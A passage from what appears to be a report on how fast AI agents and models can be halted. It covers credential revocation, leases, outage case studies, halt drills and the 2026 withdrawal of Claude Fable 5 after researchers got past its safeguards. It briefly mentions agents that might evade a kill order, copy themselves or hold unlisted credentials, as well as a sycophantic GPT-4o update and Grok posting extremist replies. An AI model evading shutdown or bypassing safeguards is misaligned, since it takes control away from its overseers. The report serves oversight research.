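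Unlisted credentials also make it harder to verify a halt. Leon found that Google's monitoring graph groups rejected requests from all deleted keys under a single "UNKNOWN" label. An investigator who sees traffic under that label can't tell whether the halted agent is still trying to get in or an unrelated program is using a different deleted key.

Time limits are also weak against fast agents, since an agent making five calls a second can make 1,500 in the last five minutes of a token's life. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests limiting the number of operations instead, so that an agent can't exceed 50 calls, for example, however late the revocation arrives. Sub-agents need a shared limit, since ten of them with 50 calls each could make 500. For a shared limit on purchases, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the system check the remaining quantity and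 reserve part of it in one indivisible step, so that two agents can't both claim the last item.

### Leases that lapse by themselves

A revocation has to reach every enforcement point, and Liu and colleagues note that no protocol can get new information to a gateway while it is unreachable. A lease, which expires unless renewed, avoids this problem. If the network fails or the controller stops responding, renewals stop and the agent loses access after at most the lease term plus any clock error. Zhu and Wang consider leased credentials effective provided that every use passes through the check and the lease also covers derived credentials. Neither revocation nor a lapsed lease recalls work that a service has already accepted.

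Short leases can stop agents needlessly. If a controller tries to renew a three-minute lease every minute, three failures in a row end it. If each attempt independently fails 1% of the time, three in a row happen about once in a million. But 10,000 agents make 14.4 million attempts a day, so about 14 agents would stop needlessly every day. Doubling the term to six minutes makes these stops extremely rare, but every agent still stops at once if the controller is down for longer than the term.

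A lease can also expire halfway through a job, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists among the problems with time-limited permissions. An operator could reduce the damage by having the agent's program start only steps it can finish before the lease ends.

Something other than the agent must control the renewals. If that controller renews automatically and nobody notices that the agent is misbehaving, the lease will never lapse. Leases limit propagation time, but they don't shorten the time it takes to detect a problem or decide to act on it.

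### Products that cut agents off

MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch blocks the credentials an agent needs. The company told Axios that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it", but did not say how long a stop takes. The claim is plausible for requests that pass through MuleSoft's own checkpoint. If the agent can directly use a key issued by another company, the delay depends on that company. At Google alone, it could be five seconds or 23 minutes.

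NVIDIA combines credential controls with a network barrier. Its OpenShell software runs each agent in a sandbox, an environment with limited outside access. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, restarting the sandbox issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones, and deleting it prevents a frozen agent from resuming. The Sentry design monitors the agent from separate hardware. NVIDIA's claim of a quarantine within milliseconds is believable because one nearby device can drop the agent's traffic without waiting for distant databases to update. The quarantine would not stop copies of the agent or its credentials from being used if they were already elsewhere.

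ERNW's tests offer independent evidence that network rules can work this quickly. When a token arrived from outside an approved range of addresses, all four Microsoft services rejected it immediately in every measurement. The services already had the rule and could check the address themselves. If the rule itself has to be changed, Microsoft allows up to a day for the change to take effect.

An operator can prepare for this by routing all of an agent's traffic through one gateway and configuring services that support address rules to accept the agent's tokens only from that gateway's address. Closing the gateway then cuts the agent off, and a stolen token won't work from any other address. Microsoft makes an exception for complicated networks. If requests reach Entra from an approved address but reach the service from a different one, Entra issues a one-hour token that suspends the service's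 address checks, unless the administrator has turned on strict enforcement.

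## How do software companies use and rehearse emergency switches?

An operator that has prepared a way to cut off an agent can't be sure it will work in an emergency. Large software companies have published detailed accounts of outages in which an emergency switch took a long time to deploy, caused the outage or couldn't be reached. These companies were trying to restore a service rather than halt one, but they also had to get an urgent change to a huge number of machines.

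### Five outages and what delayed the fix

Google Cloud checks each request to its services against policies on permissions and usage limits. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new check to the software that does this, along with a "red button" to turn the check off. The new code stayed idle until about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, when an automated update added a policy with blank fields. The policy reached every region within seconds, and the software began crashing worldwide.

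According to Google's incident report, which a customer copied into Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. Although Google had written the red button two weeks earlier, it was not ready to deploy until about 25 minutes after the incident began, and rolling it out everywhere took roughly another 15.

Recovery took longer still, up to 2 hours 40 minutes in the Iowa region, according to the incident report. The restarting software there overloaded a database by sending it too many queries at once. In an earlier summary, Google (2025) reported that the whole incident lasted three hours, from 10:49 to 13:49, and that every other region had recovered by 12:48.

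An operator should therefore time a switch from the moment somebody decides to use it, and prepare as much as possible in advance. The outage also affected tools that a customer might need to stop an agent. Google's list of affected services includes its permission system and web console, but virtual machines that were already running carried on. A customer with a misbehaving agent on one of those machines might have had trouble revoking its permissions until the outage ended.

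A kill switch triggered an outage on 5 December 2025 at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites. Its engineers were turning off an internal tool for testing firewall rules, using a switch designed to disable a misbehaving rule quickly. According to Cloudflare (2025), staff had used this switch several times before and followed the written procedure, but they had never applied it to a rule with the action "execute", which runs a second set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the second set, but the code that ran next needed results from that set and failed without them, because of a bug that had gone unnoticed for many years.

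The change went out at 08:47 UTC and was everywhere by 08:48. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service was normal a minute later. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes Cloudflare as "burned by a system designed to improve reliability".

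A switch's past successes are weak evidence that it will work on a new kind of target. If an AI operator's session stop has worked a hundred times on single agents, the operator still needs to test it on a session with sub-agents or a tool call in progress.

Cloudflare's kill switch used a system that updates every server within seconds, with no gradual rollout. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes how most configuration changes now go out in stages, and how software reverses them automatically if it detects trouble. Staged rollout would probably have contained the December failure, but it is poorly suited to an emergency stop that has to reach every server quickly. An AI operator could stage its ordinary changes and keep a fast path for stop orders, provided it tests that path regularly.

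The security firm CrowdStrike found that withdrawing a faulty file does not stop the copies already in use. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent its customers' Windows computers a data file that made them crash. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices were affected, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

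The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file, but it did not repair those that were already crashing and restarting in a loop. At first, people had to fix these by hand, and CrowdStrike did not introduce automated repairs until 22 July. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the company's Windows installations were online by 24 July and about 99%, within the normal weekly variation, by 29 July. Both percentages include computers that never crashed, so they overstate the share of crashed computers that were working again.

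If a developer withdrew a faulty agent from its download page, copies already installed on customers' computers would keep running. The developer would need a separate way to reach those copies that still works when the agent is malfunctioning.

On 4 October 2021, a command meant to assess spare capacity on Facebook's main network during routine maintenance instead disconnected all of the company's data centres. A checking tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that its engineers could not reach the data centres through either the normal network or the separate emergency network. Many of the tools they would have used to investigate had also failed because they relied on the company's internet address system, which was unreachable too.

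The outage at Facebook, now Meta, began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern time, Communications of the ACM reported, and lasted more than six hours, according to Meta (2023). Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. When the network returned, so many engineers and programs queried the monitoring systems that some had four to ten times their usual peak load, and monitoring worked poorly for several more hours. The controls for stopping an AI system should therefore not depend on the network, sign-in service or servers that the stop might take down.

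An AI service had a comparable failure on 27 February 2026, when Google changed the settings of a safety filter shared by all its Gemini models. The filter began to fail on certain requests, and customers in several US regions received errors. The errors began at 04:37 Pacific time, an automated alert came at 04:54, and service was fully back by 06:35 (Google Cloud, 2026). Google did not say when its engineers began to reverse the change, so it is unclear how much of the 101 minutes after the alert went to finding the cause and how much to deploying the fix.

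| Outage | Time for the fault to spread | Time until the fix was in place | Time until service was normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 2025 | Seconds | 40 min | 2 h 40 min to 3 h |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | About 1 min | 25 min | 25 min |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Up to 78 min | 78 min, for new downloads only | Nearly 11 days |
| Facebook, 2021 | Almost none | Not reported separately | Over 6 h |
| Gemini, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported separately | 1 h 58 min |

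Google's engineers took 40 minutes to put the fix in place, and spent 25 of them finding the cause and preparing the red button. At Cloudflare, 24 of the 25 minutes passed before anybody reversed the change. An operator who only wants to halt a system can skip much of this work, as Knight Capital could have done by disconnecting first.

### How companies stage failures on purpose

In the early 2000s, Amazon began deliberately causing major failures in its own systems. Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter, designed its GameDay exercises, in which the company cut the power to a working facility. Employees usually had a few months to prepare but did not know which facility would fail or exactly when. Google's reliability engineers founded a similar programme, DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing), in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*.

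Netflix developed a related practice called chaos engineering, in which engineers run controlled experiments that cause failures in a live system. Unlike game days, which also test people and procedures, these experiments mostly test software, and a company can automate them and run them continuously.

In *Chaos Engineering* (2017), Netflix's engineers recommend judging an experiment by a measurement that reflects what users experience. Netflix itself uses the number of video streams that start each second. An experiment on one of its servers might go like this:

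1. The engineers state a hypothesis, such as "If this server fails, just as many streams will start each second."
2. They limit the number of users the experiment could affect.
3. They shut the server down.
4. They compare the number of streams starting with the normal level.
5. If the number falls below an agreed limit, they abort the experiment and restore the server.

*Observability and Chaos Engineering on System Calls for Containerized Applications in Docker* (2019) lists the second step, under the name "blast radius control", as a fifth principle alongside Netflix's original four. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes how Google limits the damage from its tests. Every test needs a plan for reversing it, and staff in a command centre watch all the tests and step in when one goes wrong. A team that already knows its service would fail a test can exempt it, because nobody would learn anything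 from the outage. Even with these precautions, DiRT has caused accidental outages and sometimes cost Google revenue.

Meta has recently gone further by cutting power to whole regions, each a group of data-centre buildings, without taking protective steps beforehand. According to Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026), engineers started with regions not yet in service and "shadow" regions that imitated live ones. They then moved on to the newest and smallest live regions, and later to large ones that ran AI workloads.

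Meta found a fault that could easily occur in an AI halt. When power fails, Meta's software signals services to shut down. The signal also shut down the software that managed the shutdown, so some services never received it and nothing else could stop them. Meta fixed this by making the managing software ignore power-related shutdown signals. An AI operator likewise needs the program that sends stop orders to keep running until every other part has stopped.

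An AI operator can use the rest of the method only with a different aim. The usual chaos experiment succeeds if the service survives, and companies have built software to make sure it does. When Meta takes a region out of service, for example, its software can move the region's work elsewhere within minutes. If a misbehaving agent ran on such a system, the software might restart it in another region when its servers were cut off. A halt drill should therefore test that the chosen agent stops everywhere and that unrelated services keep running.

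### Does rehearsal make people faster?

Companies that run these exercises are convinced that the exercises help, and have some good anecdotes to support this. In Google's first test of its emergency communications plan, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people did, and Google discovered that the call could hold only 40. Some failures that caused serious trouble in Google's exercises were easy to resolve when the company repeated them two or three years later.

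As Facebook restored its services after the 2021 outage, it had to avoid a surge of traffic and power use. It credited years of practice at shutting down and restarting data centres for a relatively quick recovery without further large failures. The drills had never simulated the loss of the whole network, so they did not help engineers get into the data centres.

Meta's monitoring teams have a longer record. About every 30 days, automation takes their services out of one region, on a day that nobody chooses, and users rarely notice. Meta reports that when gas shortages threatened a European data centre's electricity supply in 2022, some of the largest monitoring systems ran without that data centre for days. This is good evidence that the software could cope, but it does not show that people responded faster.

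None of these accounts compares teams that rehearsed with similar teams that didn't. They also come from companies that chose to run the exercises and had reasons to present them favorably. The wider literature has the same weakness. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 articles by chaos engineering practitioners, 32 of them from vendors' websites. It sorted their advice into ten concepts but did not measure whether following the advice shortened outages.

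Rehearsal probably makes a halt faster, because drills uncover specific causes of delay, such as a plan nobody can find or a phone line that can't take enough callers. How much time it saves is unknown. A large company could measure this cheaply by choosing half of its teams at random to rehearse every month for a year, then timing every team in the same surprise drill.

### A halt drill for an AI service

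Operators can use the same methods to rehearse halting an AI system. The main addition is a set of harmless actions with serial numbers, which show whether anything got through after the stop.

1. Choose the system to halt and list every enforcement point the order must reach. Write the hypothesis as a time, such as "No marked action will take effect more than ten minutes after the order."
2. Appoint a coordinator who is not on call, and agree on when the coordinator will abort the drill. Check that the team can restore the service.
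3. Plant marked actions wherever work can wait or continue, including queues, sub-agents, scheduled jobs and outside services.
4. Tell the on-call team to halt the system, without having told them when the drill would happen.
5. Record when each enforcement point received the order, when it applied the order, and when the last marked action from that point took effect.
6. Keep looking for late effects after the team reports that the system has stopped.
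7. Restore the service in stages, and remove any marked actions that are still waiting.

The first drill should use a test copy of the system. Later drills can use a small part of the live service and then larger parts, as Meta did with its regions. A test copy is safer, but *Weathering the Unexpected* warns that the settings of isolated test environments sometimes differ significantly from those of the real system.

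For the invented retailer whose agent handles refunds, a marked action could be a one-cent refund to an account the retailer owns. It has to follow the same route as a real refund. If the payment firm handles test refunds separately, the drill will measure the wrong queue. The payment firm should agree to the drill beforehand, or it may treat hundreds of tiny refunds as fraud.

Some marked refunds should go through before the stop order, because otherwise a missing refund might only mean that the test was broken. If each server then requests a marked refund every ten seconds, its last accepted request shows when it stopped, to within about ten seconds. Other marked actions should wait in queues or in jobs scheduled for later. An unrelated agent can also send marked actions, and if those stop too, the order reached further than intended.

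Meta checks its monitoring in a similar way. A program called MonMon puts artificial data into live systems, then checks that the data has arrived and that an alert reaches the on-call engineer in time. An AI operator could use this idea to measure detection as well. The coordinator would have the agent make a suspicious pattern of marked refunds and wait for the on-call team to notice, instead of ordering the stop. This version of the drill would cover all four stages of stop time, but the coordinator would need a deadline for ending it if nobody notices.

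Companies can run a surprise drill without deceiving anyone once it begins. Google sends its engineers real pages during exercises but makes clear that they are for a test, so that nobody puts a drill ahead of a genuine emergency. Staff know weeks or months in advance roughly when to expect a drill. This is a sensible compromise, though people may be more alert during that period than on an ordinary night.

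Suppose the retailer runs its drill at 1:10 a.m. All 300 servers confirm the order within 14 seconds. At 1:12, the hosting software detects that they have stopped and starts standby copies, which nobody had put on the list, in another region. The coordinator sees marked refunds with new serial numbers still arriving at the payment firm. An engineer shuts down the standby copies at 1:31, and the payment firm pays the last marked refund at 1:39, after its usual eight-minute hold. The order-to-halt time is 29 minutes, although a dashboard of the original servers would have shown a complete stop in 14 seconds.

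Monitoring for late effects should continue until the last planted job was due to run and the longest-lived credential has expired. If the agent's tokens last an hour, for example, 20 minutes of monitoring can't show that they have all expired. If the agent can schedule jobs to run overnight, at least some drills should include a whole night of monitoring.

Restoring a service deserves as much attention as stopping it. In 2025, Google's software overloaded its database while restarting because it lacked randomised delays between attempts to reconnect. When Meta restarted whole regions, it found that two services may each need the other to start first. Its engineers now test for these loops before releasing new software and keep a separate recovery kit to break any they miss.

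The operator should also record the restoration time, because a false alarm does more harm the longer the service stays down. A manager who knows the service can be back in five minutes will probably order a stop more readily than one who expects to lose the whole day.

### Drills at night, without key people or tools

A first drill usually takes place on a weekday with the experts nearby, and the time it records may be close to the best possible. Real incidents may happen in worse conditions, so later drills should add those conditions, starting with one at a time. If a drill at night with the manager absent and the dashboard down takes an hour, the team won't know which of the three caused the delay.

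At night, the main difficulty is reaching someone who can act. The on-call engineer may be asleep, and the payment firm may have nobody on duty who can cancel a queue. Offices in other time zones can help, but only if alerts reach them. When Google simulated an earthquake that cut off its headquarters, offices elsewhere had to take over, but redirecting the alerts to them depended on a system disabled in the simulation.

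To simulate the absence of key staff, the coordinator tells them they are unreachable until the drill ends. Google excludes experts and leaders from some exercises. In the earthquake drill, a backup system for approving internal requests worked, but everyone who could approve important requests was at the disconnected headquarters, and only they could name substitutes.

In another exercise, staff at a data centre needed diesel for its generators and could not reach the usual approvers. They did not know where to find the documented procedure for emergency spending, and one employee offered to put a six-figure bill on a personal credit card. Likewise, the person on duty at an AI operator may never have seen its written instructions for a halt. To test this, the coordinator should pick someone who has never given a stop order and see whether that person can find the instructions, authenticate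 and send the order alone.

To test without the usual tools, a company takes away the dashboard, the chat system or the sign-in service. One Google exercise brought down the facility that housed the company's paging system. Alerts piled up and went out by the thousand when the test ended, and engineers could not tell real alerts from those the drill had caused.

Cloudflare uses its own products to secure its internal systems, so a failure in its network can cut engineers off from the tools they need to fix it. Before 2026, only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, which gave access to few tools. The company has now built backup routes to 18 key services. Cloudflare reports that, after exercises with small teams, it ran a drill with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026. It did not publish how long participants took.

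A backup can also fail because engineers aren't used to it. Meta considered running some of its monitoring on another company's systems but decided against it, partly because engineers would be less effective with unfamiliar tools during a severe outage. It also judged that moving all its monitoring outside would cost too much. For an AI halt, the backup could be much simpler, such as a separate account that can only revoke the agent's credentials and close its gateway. The on-call team could use it in every third or fourth drill to stay familiar.

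Emergency access also creates a security risk, because an intruder who obtains it could shut the service down. Facebook decided after its outage that strong everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That choice is harder for an AI operator, because a harmful system keeps acting while staff get through the security checks. Limiting the emergency account to stop commands would reduce the risk without slowing staff down.

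### What a drill cannot reproduce

The coordinator of a drill has already decided that the system should stop, but in a real incident somebody has to make that decision with incomplete evidence, and stopping may do customers serious harm. The staff in Tokyo knew how to halt trading in J-Com but worried about the effect on other investors.

The agent also behaves normally throughout a drill. A misbehaving agent might have copied itself to a server that nobody knows about or obtained a credential that is not on any list. The coordinator could hide an extra copy to see whether the team finds it, but this tests only the hiding places that the coordinator thinks of.

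Few operators will halt a service with millions of users just for practice, and smaller drills can miss faults that appear only at full scale. In the Google outage of June 2025, the database overload affected some of the larger regions, while smaller ones recovered first, so a drill in a small region might not have revealed the problem. Meta has now shut down large regions in drills, but says most of its earlier exercises tested storage and databases and it is still extending the method to live user traffic.

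A drill also tests a system only in its condition that day. On 14 October 2026, a routine test of the backup generators at a Google data centre in Britain revealed a problem, and workers disconnected one of the site's two main power lines to fix the problem. Six days later the other line failed, and the generators did not start because their controller still detected voltage on the disconnected line. This fault appeared only when both lines were in an unusual state, so repeating the routine test might never have revealed it.

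Google Cloud says that on-site staff now practise the updated emergency procedure twice per shift, far more often than the yearly or quarterly exercises common elsewhere. They practise this often because the site's batteries last about five minutes, which leaves no time to look up the steps. If an AI system could do serious harm within minutes, the people on call would need similar practice, although software could run many of the technical tests without them.

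Outside companies also limit what a drill can cover. A bank may refuse to let marked payments into its live queue, or may cancel them faster than usual because it knows about the drill. The operator should then list the bank's response time as unknown. Even ten drills without a failure can't rule out a high failure rate.

Meta's published exercises covered regions with AI workloads, but they tested whether its services could survive a power loss. They do not show how long it takes to halt an AI system. It is unclear whether any AI developer has published the results of a drill that halts a model or an agent. Such results would be especially useful if they included the drills that failed and the enforcement points that responded last.

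## How long does it take to withdraw a frontier model from its users?

The closest thing to a public halt drill for a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, was a real withdrawal in June 2026. On Friday 12 June, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both from everyone. One customer's log shows that Anthropic's servers began refusing requests 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. In a PBS News interview by Sy and Hudgins, Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar called the order the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company to shut off its models.

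Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had released both three days before the order.

### An afternoon of calls

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Thursday 11 June. The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or take the models off the market.

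Accounts differ slightly on when the ultimatum came. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times report carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, puts the call at 1:15. The deadline was therefore 2:30 or 2:45, and both models were still running when it passed.

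Anthropic and officials spent the afternoon arguing about whether the models should be withdrawn at all. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to officials in three calls. He argued that the bypass was narrow and much less serious than one that would remove all the safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, later said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem, but a person briefed on the conversations denied this. Anthropic complained that it had been given only verbal evidence.

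Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* records that the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. The decision time, measured from when Jassy's warning reached somebody with the power to act on it, was about a day. The full stop time has no natural starting point because nobody has reported any harm from the bypass.

### When requests began to fail

Anthropic posted a notice on its status page at 8:50 p.m. Eastern on Friday, 12 June, almost three and a half hours after the order, saying it had suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. IsDown's copy of the notice, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), gives the time as 12:50 a.m. on 13 June, without a time zone. IsDown also lists an AWS notice at 1:26 a.m., which Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) lists at 01:26 UTC, so IsDown's times are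 in UTC.

At 9:01 p.m., the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that he could still use Fable in the Claude app and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He also had a script send the word "hi" about once a minute to Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs call the model. Fable replied at 9:57:59, but the next attempt failed at 9:59:00 with a message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8.

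Other platforms left much thinner records.

| Where users reached Fable 5 | First public notice (Eastern time) | Evidence of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | 8:50 p.m. | One user's requests worked at 9:57:59 and failed at 9:59:00 |
| Claude app and Claude Code | 8:50 p.m. | Both still worked for the same user at 9:01 |
| Amazon's cloud | 9:26 p.m. | No measured time |
| Google's and Microsoft's clouds | Not reported | Not reported |
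| GitHub Copilot | 12 June, no time given | No measured time |
| Notion | 11:04 p.m. | Off by the time of the notice |
| Netlify | 4:25 a.m. on Saturday | Failing by the time of the notice |

The notice came 69 minutes before the API cut-off that Willison measured. If attackers had been using Fable, the notice would have given them a reason to hurry. In this case the early warning did little harm and gave customers some time to prepare, but an operator halting a system that is doing damage should stop it before announcing the halt.

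It is harder to say how much of the 4 hours and 38 minutes was technical work, because Anthropic has not published when it told its engineers to act. The company had to read a legal order that threatened criminal penalties, and its executives were still talking to officials. The engineers probably had their instructions by the time the notice went up. If so, carrying them out took at least 69 minutes and at most the full 4 hours and 38 minutes. Even the 69 minutes may include deliberate waiting, since the cut-off came a minute before 7 p.m. in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based, and the company may have scheduled it for 7.

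The change took no more than 61 seconds for Willison's account. His log can't show whether other accounts stopped at the same moment. It also can't show what happened to long tasks already in progress, because each of his requests lasted only a few seconds. So it is unclear whether Anthropic could have met the 90-minute deadline if it had agreed immediately. Refusing requests for a named model is a simple change on one service, but Anthropic didn't run every service that offered Fable.

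### Several clouds, several switches

On the day of its release, Fable was available through Anthropic's own API, AWS, Microsoft Foundry and other services (InfoQ, *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*, 2026), including Google Cloud (Gerstenhaber, *Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Each cloud company controls access for its own customers, so Anthropic had to pass the order on to each company.

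The AWS notice reported that Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access "for all users in all regions", but not that AWS had finished doing so. An hour later, a reseller had stopped offering Fable because of AWS's announced pause, according to APIYI's *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026). This only slightly narrows down when AWS cut off access, because the reseller was reacting to an announcement and did not report testing whether requests still worked. Anthropic's request must have reached AWS by 9:26 p.m., which was up to four hours after the order. If Anthropic finished its own preparations before telling the cloud providers, it could easily have saved time by telling them earlier.

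After the cloud providers come the companies that build Fable into their own products. GitHub (2026), for example, had offered it to customers on four plans of Copilot, its coding assistant, and suspended it throughout Copilot on 12 June. These companies add hundreds of places where a user might encounter the model, but little to the time needed to withdraw it. Their software has to send each request to a server that runs Fable, so once that server stops accepting requests, the request fails even if the company does nothing.

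This is why Netlify, which hosts websites, could post its notice six and a half hours after the API cut-off without prolonging the halt. According to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026), the company reported that requests were already failing. It marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable came back, so status pages are a poor guide to when a withdrawal starts or ends.

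### Why the stop covered everyone

The order was narrower than the withdrawal because it barred only foreign nationals, whether abroad or inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner within the country as a "deemed export", so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. A Canadian engineer in Seattle may share an employer, an account and an internet address with an American colleague.

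Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it cut off both of them because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. On a web forum, antirez asked why it could not request passports and admit the people who qualified. Another user answered that this would take a lot of time and money to build. A company could build such a check, as banks do, but not in an evening. Companies would also have had to sort their own staff "by citizenship rather than role", as the law firm Steptoe put it.

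Shortly before, Anthropic had managed a narrower stop, revoking a foreign organisation's access to Mythos after the White House objected. Axios' *They screwed us* quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the customer was a global telecom company. That stop applied to a single customer, and Anthropic's systems already recorded customers but not nationality.

The later partial restoration followed the same pattern. On 26 June the government approved a set of US organisations, and Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 only for them. An operator can therefore stop part of a deployment quickly only if it selects users by information already in its records, such as customer, region or account type. To prepare for a possible order based on some other category, the operator has to collect that information beforehand. Collecting every user's nationality would seriously intrude on people who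 will probably never be subject to such an order.

Blocking only the bypass would have been narrower still. Anthropic eventually did this by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses. Anthropic says it blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. Fable then passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8. But the classifier was not available on 12 June, and it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The broad stop took hours, while the fix and the negotiations around it took over two weeks.

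### What happened to the products built on Fable

Anthropic described Fable as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". The company's other models kept working, so most of these users could switch, though not always to an equally good model. One writer at ServeTheHome had a software project "stopped in its tracks" because the older models were much less accurate on it.

The consultant Camille Stewart Gloster told Bloomberg Government that many companies with access to Mythos were using it to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). By Sunday, more than a hundred security and technology executives had signed a letter asking the administration to lift the ban. Many of the people using Mythos for defense were presumably Americans whom the order did not mention, and they lost access because the stop was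 so broad.

Withdrawing an agent's model may not halt the agent, because the software around the model can keep running. When Fable was withdrawn, people who selected it in a GitLab chat tool got an error, but the program behind the tool kept running and its error rate climbed. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) reports that engineers had to remove the model from two services and users had to choose another by hand.

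Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, told customers that custom agents set to use Fable would use Opus 4.8 instead, in a notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026). For most customers that was the best outcome. But if one of those agents had been sending out confidential documents on bad instructions, it could have kept sending them with the new model, because its credentials and instructions were still in place. Withdrawing a model halts an agent only if no other model replaces it, and many developers add an automatic replacement so that their products keep working during an outage.

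A replacement model also needs spare capacity. IsDown lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 from 10:03 p.m., four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable. A rush of users from Fable to Opus 4.8 would explain the timing, but it may be a coincidence, since Opus 4.8 had similar trouble on 15 and 16 June and no source connects the two events. An operator who withdraws a popular model should still expect such a rush.

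### Eighteen days to come back

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide, starting with its own platform and apps. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry were to follow "as quickly as possible". Notion closed its incident that evening. The outage lasted between 18 and 19 days. Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?* (2026) ranks it as Anthropic's longest incident in a year. A typical incident that year lasted five hours.

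Hardly any of that time was technical. Anthropic still had the weights and announced the return only a day in advance. The delay came from the new classifier, further tests by government researchers and the agreement to lift the controls. On the day of the withdrawal, nobody outside the negotiations could tell how long it would last. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told customers that the company did not know "if or when" the model would return.

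Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for reporting bypasses around the clock, and has promised to begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe ones as soon as it confirms their severity. These changes should speed up detection and decision, but the promise has no time limit and depends on confirming severity, which the two sides could not agree on in June.

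### Rolling back a version

Two earlier cases show what happens when a company decides for itself that something it released has to go.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The company monitored use over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

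OpenAI's rollback took a day, compared with an evening for Anthropic's withdrawal, but it involved more work. A provider withdrawing a model only has to refuse requests, while one rolling back a version has to keep answering them as it moves users to the older version. OpenAI said it did this slowly to keep the service stable. The quick change to the instructions made the wait more tolerable by reducing the fault before the rollback was complete.

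The second case involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it began posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler. In a statement on X that month, xAI traced the fault to an update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed active for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. The update had restored old instructions that, among other things, made the bot echo extremist posts it was replying to. The company noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and turned the bot off that afternoon. At least three hours passed between noticing the problem and ending it, even though xAI and X belonged to the same group and no outside cloud company had to agree to the shutdown.

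| Case | What the company withdrew | Time before the order to stop | Time to carry it out | What users had afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Two models | About a day after Amazon's warning | 4 h 38 min, for one API user | Older Claude models |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | One version of a model | About 3 days after the full release | About 24 h | The previous version |
| Grok on X, 2025 | The bot's replies | Not reported separately | Not reported separately; 16 h in all | No replies until xAI restored the bot |

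OpenAI and xAI reported their own times, and neither published a log that outsiders could use to check them. Still, the slowest part of the GPT-4o case was clearly noticing the fault and deciding to act. An automatic monitor would not easily have caught it, because the service was running normally and many users liked the answers. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's other tests looked good and it went ahead with the release.

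The great advantage of a rollback is that users keep a working product under the same name. Programs that call the model need no changes, and their owners may not even notice. The drawback, as with Notion's agents, is that everything built on the model keeps acting, so a rollback halts only what the new version did differently. It also requires an earlier version that people trust. Anthropic had none for Fable, the first model of its class to reach the public, so it had to choose between the full model and an older, weaker one.

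### Weights that anyone can download

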